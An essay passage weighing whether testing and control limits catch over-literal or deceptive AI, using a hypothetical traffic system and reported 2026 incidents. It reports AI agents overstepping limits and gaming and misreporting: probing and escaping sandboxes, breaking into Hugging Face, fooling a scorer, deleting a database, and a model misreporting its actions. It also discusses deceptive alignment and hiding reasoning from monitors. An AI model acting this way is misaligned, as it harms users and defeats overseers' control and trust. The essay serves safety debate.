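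Comparisons within one model provide better evidence. OpenAI found that the longer it let a model work on an ExploitGym task, the more likely the model was to probe the sandbox and eventually join the message board, so more thought didn't lead the agents back to what OpenAI had meant. In early experiments after the attack, OpenAI ran the test with the instructions and software it uses in its products. The tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases, though the underlying model was just as capable. A model's inclination to exceed its task seems to depend heavily on its training and instructions.

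Ability matters more for what happens once an agent has decided to go too far. On 8 May an OpenAI agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet and failed. Before the end of the month other agents had succeeded, partly by using what earlier ones had left on the shared server. A weak system with the same inclination does little damage and may never attract attention. The agents in the 2022 traffic simulation, for example, could only keep cars waiting on a ramp.

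### How serious the harm was

These agents broke rules, broke into computer systems, took data and tried to deceive, but none of them planned to kill anyone. Their behavior is much closer to the traffic example's proposal to destroy cars than to its proposal to kill people, because they disregarded other people's interests to get a better score. The closest case to killing a person is still the experiment researchers staged with the executive in the server room.

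In rare cases, the agents also showed restraint. METR describes an agent that had gained access to an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset. It asked the other agents for consent and dropped the idea after one vetoed it because it would mean manipulating a real person. Another agent refrained from using a credential that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, though it kept exploring them. A third recognised the attack as malicious and took no part in it. These cases suggest that the agents treated harm to people and destruction as more serious than unauthorised access.

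A rule against killing might well be even stronger. The incidents can't confirm this, because nobody's life depended on the machines the agents attacked, and METR's investigators didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. An agent that broke into a hospital's computers for information about its score could endanger patients without considering whether to kill them.

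## Whether testing would stop an over-literal system

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and nobody had put them in charge of anything. A sensible council would also test a traffic system before giving it control of the roads. So even if a capable system could push a narrow goal to an extreme, people might discover this during testing and never give it that control.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say organisations don't trust a system with important decisions until it has proved reliable in less critical ones, and that a machine that lacked common sense or took its orders too literally "would fail these earlier tests". Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic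 laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it, so it would never be put in charge of a factory.

Pinker makes a similar argument from the history of engineering. He says engineers develop AI step by step like any other technology, test it before they use it, and keep adjusting it for safety. During the twentieth century, governments and engineers used accident statistics to improve rules, devices and designs. By his figures, death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their peak, and this did not require getting rid of cars. In his letter on the website Why Evolution Is True, he adds that no complex technology serves only one goal, and gives the safety guard on his food processor as an example.

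Both versions hold only if a dangerous fault shows while the stakes are low, testers notice it, developers act on it, and a system that behaves well in tests keeps doing so in use.

### Small faults and missed faults

Over-literal behaviour does show up in small tasks. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes an AI agent that got someone into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations. As in the traffic example, the agent carried out the instruction by removing the people who stood in the way. Another agent ran into a problem during a routine task at a company and deleted the company's database and all its backups.

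Neither agent was close to controlling a city, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. But both were already doing real work for users, so any earlier testing had either missed the fault or failed to keep the agent out of use.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that testers can miss faults that look obvious afterwards. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures. A more serious example is a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own checks, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which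 doesn't help predict sepsis before a doctor suspects it.

They think such failures are one reason organisations are slow to adopt complex AI where lives are at stake. That is probably right, but hospitals were already using the sepsis tool when its weakness was discovered.

Developers can also overlook a bad objective for years if its harms are hard to trace. In a discussion with Pinker for the Future of Life Institute, Russell recalls the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, saying that only someone extremely stupid would put an incorrect objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. When Russell asked about maximising clicks, LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped doing that years earlier because it was the incorrect objective.

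Narayanan and Kapoor think social media is harder to police than transport because its harms are harder to trace. When a car fails, people can usually connect the injury to the car, whereas researchers still disagree about what recommendation algorithms do to society. An AI traffic system would fall in between. Everyone would notice a crash at a junction it controlled, but if a patient died because the system made an ambulance take a detour, the death would appear in the hospital's figures, not the road-safety department's.

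### A system that understands its testers

Repeated trials are good at exposing a system that misunderstands its instructions, but much worse at exposing one that understands both the instructions and the testers but has a different objective. Such a system might behave well until it had enough power to pursue that objective, a possibility called deceptive alignment. It might cooperate simply because resistance would probably fail, as in the shutdown calculation.

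A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the two cases differ. Before any tests, the council gives a new system a 60% chance of sharing its aim, a 35% chance of misreading instructions, and a 5% chance of understanding them but having a different objective. A system that shares the council's aim passes every test, and one that misreads instructions fails one test in ten. The table shows the probabilities the council should assign after a run of passes.

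| What the system is like | Before testing | After 100 passes, if a hidden objective never shows | After 100 passes, if it shows in 1% of tests | After 500 passes, if it shows in 1% of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the council's aim | 60% | 92.3% | 97.0% | 99.95% |
| Misreads instructions | 35% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Has a different objective | 5% | 7.7% | 3.0% | 0.05% |

A hundred passed tests practically rule out misunderstanding. But if a hidden objective never shows in tests, those passes raise its probability from 5% to 7.7%, because they eliminate only the other explanation for bad behaviour. If the objective shows in even one test in a hundred on average, enough testing will almost certainly reveal it.

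How often testing exposes an over-literal system depends partly on whether the system can tell a test from real use. The agents in the Hugging Face attack knew they were taking a test, but this did not make them behave better, because they put their effort into fooling the scorer. Their case does not show that they could have recognised a disguised test, since OpenAI had not hidden that this was one.

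These agents also constantly revealed what they were doing by writing it down. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, see this as support for their view that AI's dangers grow gradually and people get warnings. The agents' misbehaviour became public while they were still "incompetent at hiding their traces" and far from causing serious harm. An essay in *Persuasion* likewise points out that anyone can click on a chatbot's "thinking" to read how it is interpreting an instruction.

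Both points are reassuring about present systems, but they would be less reassuring if agents learned to reason without writing their reasoning down. Kapoor and Narayanan report that this is a common fear among AI safety researchers. In the table, this change would move the council from the columns on the right towards the column where a hidden objective never shows.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but argue that defenders have advantages because developers can examine the inside of a model and use other AI systems to detect deception. They say the value of examining a model depends on its design and on how much developers invest in understanding its internals. A council that bought its traffic system from a company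 would have to rely on the company for that work.

### Options that trials don't offer

Trials can give misleading results even when the system deceives no one. Suppose the council first lets its machine run a single junction, where it can only change the timing of the lights. Whatever its objective, the worst it can do is cause a traffic jam or a few crashes.

The council then gives the system authority to close streets in one of the city's ten districts. It closes a third of them. Drivers go round the district, ambulances take slightly longer, and road deaths there fall from ten a year to six. The trial looks like a success, so the council extends the system to the whole city. The system has the same objective and again closes a third of the streets, but drivers no longer have an open district to go through instead, so the remaining roads fill up and ambulances get stuck.

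In the discussion with Pinker, Russell gives a more general version of this problem. Intel tested its Pentium chip with billions of sums and still missed an error in the chip's arithmetic, although the chip only had to calculate correctly. To test a powerful AI system in the same way, engineers would have to simulate the whole world and every way the system might be used. They would also have to notice harms that nobody had thought to measure. No list of human values mentions the colour of the sky, he says, because nobody is considering changing it, but people would be very upset if a machine changed it.

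Pinker replies that if people are too unpredictable for engineers to foresee everything a system might do, they are also too unpredictable for the system to outwit them flawlessly. This is a good answer to stories in which a machine takes over the world on its first attempt. But it doesn't address the street-closure plan, which requires no special foresight and does harm because the machine hasn't foreseen the result.

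Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably tell the council to extend the system to a second district before trying all ten. They point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how far each round of road testing could go beyond the last. Gradual expansion would probably catch the ambulance problem at three or four districts. It works less well when a system's behavior changes suddenly, as in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, where smaller neural networks let cars merge and larger ones kept them waiting on the ramp.

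### What OpenAI did with its test results in 2026

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. It also showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, and in some tests it didn't accurately report what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

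This is almost exactly what we would expect if Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is right. Testers found that a system overstepped its instructions, and its developer gave up a planned launch to keep it from the public.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had improved at finishing difficult tasks without stopping early. Jain said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. OpenAI plans to find out what went wrong and keep refining the model, so it has only postponed the problem so far. Other developers will face the same trade-off, and some may prefer the more persistent agent.

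The July attack is evidence on the other side. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, not OpenAI, detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI had spotted warning signs months earlier but hadn't acted on them, according to *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (Olson, 2026).

OpenAI reacted much faster in September than in July, but an agent in training still got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot before anyone stopped it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

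What OpenAI was testing for may explain the difference between the shelved model and these incidents. Jain said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. The agents that reached outside systems were still in evaluation or training, so they had not yet had to meet that bar. The argument from testing assumes that a test is a safe place to discover a fault, which is not true for agents that can break out of the test.

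Some writers blame careless management more than the models. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, says the laboratories' test environments were faulty and that cybersecurity standards several years old would have prevented the failures. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, want investigators to focus on managers' decisions, and they warn that talk of rogue agents could give OpenAI a defence. They may well be right about who was responsible, but that doesn't help Pinker's argument, which relies on the good sense of the people running the tests. In his discussion with Russell, Pinker acknowledged that he might have overestimated the AI community's common sense.

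Companies may become more careful if the penalties for carelessness are severe enough. Narayanan and Kapoor cite two self-driving car companies. Waymo, which they describe as having a strong safety culture, did better than its more aggressive rival Cruise, whose licence regulators revoked. OpenAI now faces inquiries from a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. In an interview with Buie-Moltz, Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia worried that punishment could lead companies to hide the faults they find. Regulators may never hear about a failed internal test, which is less visible than a car crash.

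Outsiders also have difficulty judging a company's account of its own tests. John Thickstun of Cornell University told Hindustan Times, in *‘Primarily a PR story’*, that OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face was mainly public relations, since warnings about dangerous technology also advertise its power. Someone could say the same about the shelved model, although cancelling a launch for publicity would be expensive.

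### Limiting what the system can do

Kapoor and Narayanan revised their position in September 2026. They wrote that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions" and had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. They still think recent events support their view that problems become visible before they become catastrophic. Russell also expects early warnings, which is one reason he doesn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI will destroy humanity.

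They have always wanted developers to limit what a system can do as well as test it, so that safety doesn't depend entirely on the system's objective. The 2025 essay borrows several methods from other kinds of engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task requires. A circuit breaker stops it automatically when some measure crosses a danger threshold, and a fail-safe returns equipment to a safe state after a fault. Designers can also make the system's actions reversible.

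A council could use all of these. Its system might have permission to adjust traffic lights and speed limits but no connection to the hospital's computers. Any road closure could expire after a day unless a person renewed it, and the old traffic-light timings could return automatically if ambulances slowed down. A system that stayed within those limits could not destroy the cars or kill the residents, even if its only objective was fewer road deaths. Having an official approve every action wouldn't help much because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, the official would soon start approving them without checking.

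The places a system might attack can be protected directly. Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, an account of Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier book, recommends keeping power plants off the internet, which would also help protect them from human attackers.

However, these limits only help if they hold, and OpenAI's sandbox did not. Kapoor and Narayanan believe that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but they don't think the problem of controlling increasingly capable agents is solved. They want more research, clear legal liability for companies, and standards for how companies manage these risks. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control is enough if the system's own aims are wrong.

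Limits also make a system less effective, which gives people a reason to relax them. A traffic system that can close roads only for a day will leave some dangerous roads open. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that it would be "an ever-present temptation" to let AI systems do whole tasks without people in between, but that the risks would discourage organisations from going too far. After several years of falling road deaths, the council might reasonably decide that daily renewals wasted time.
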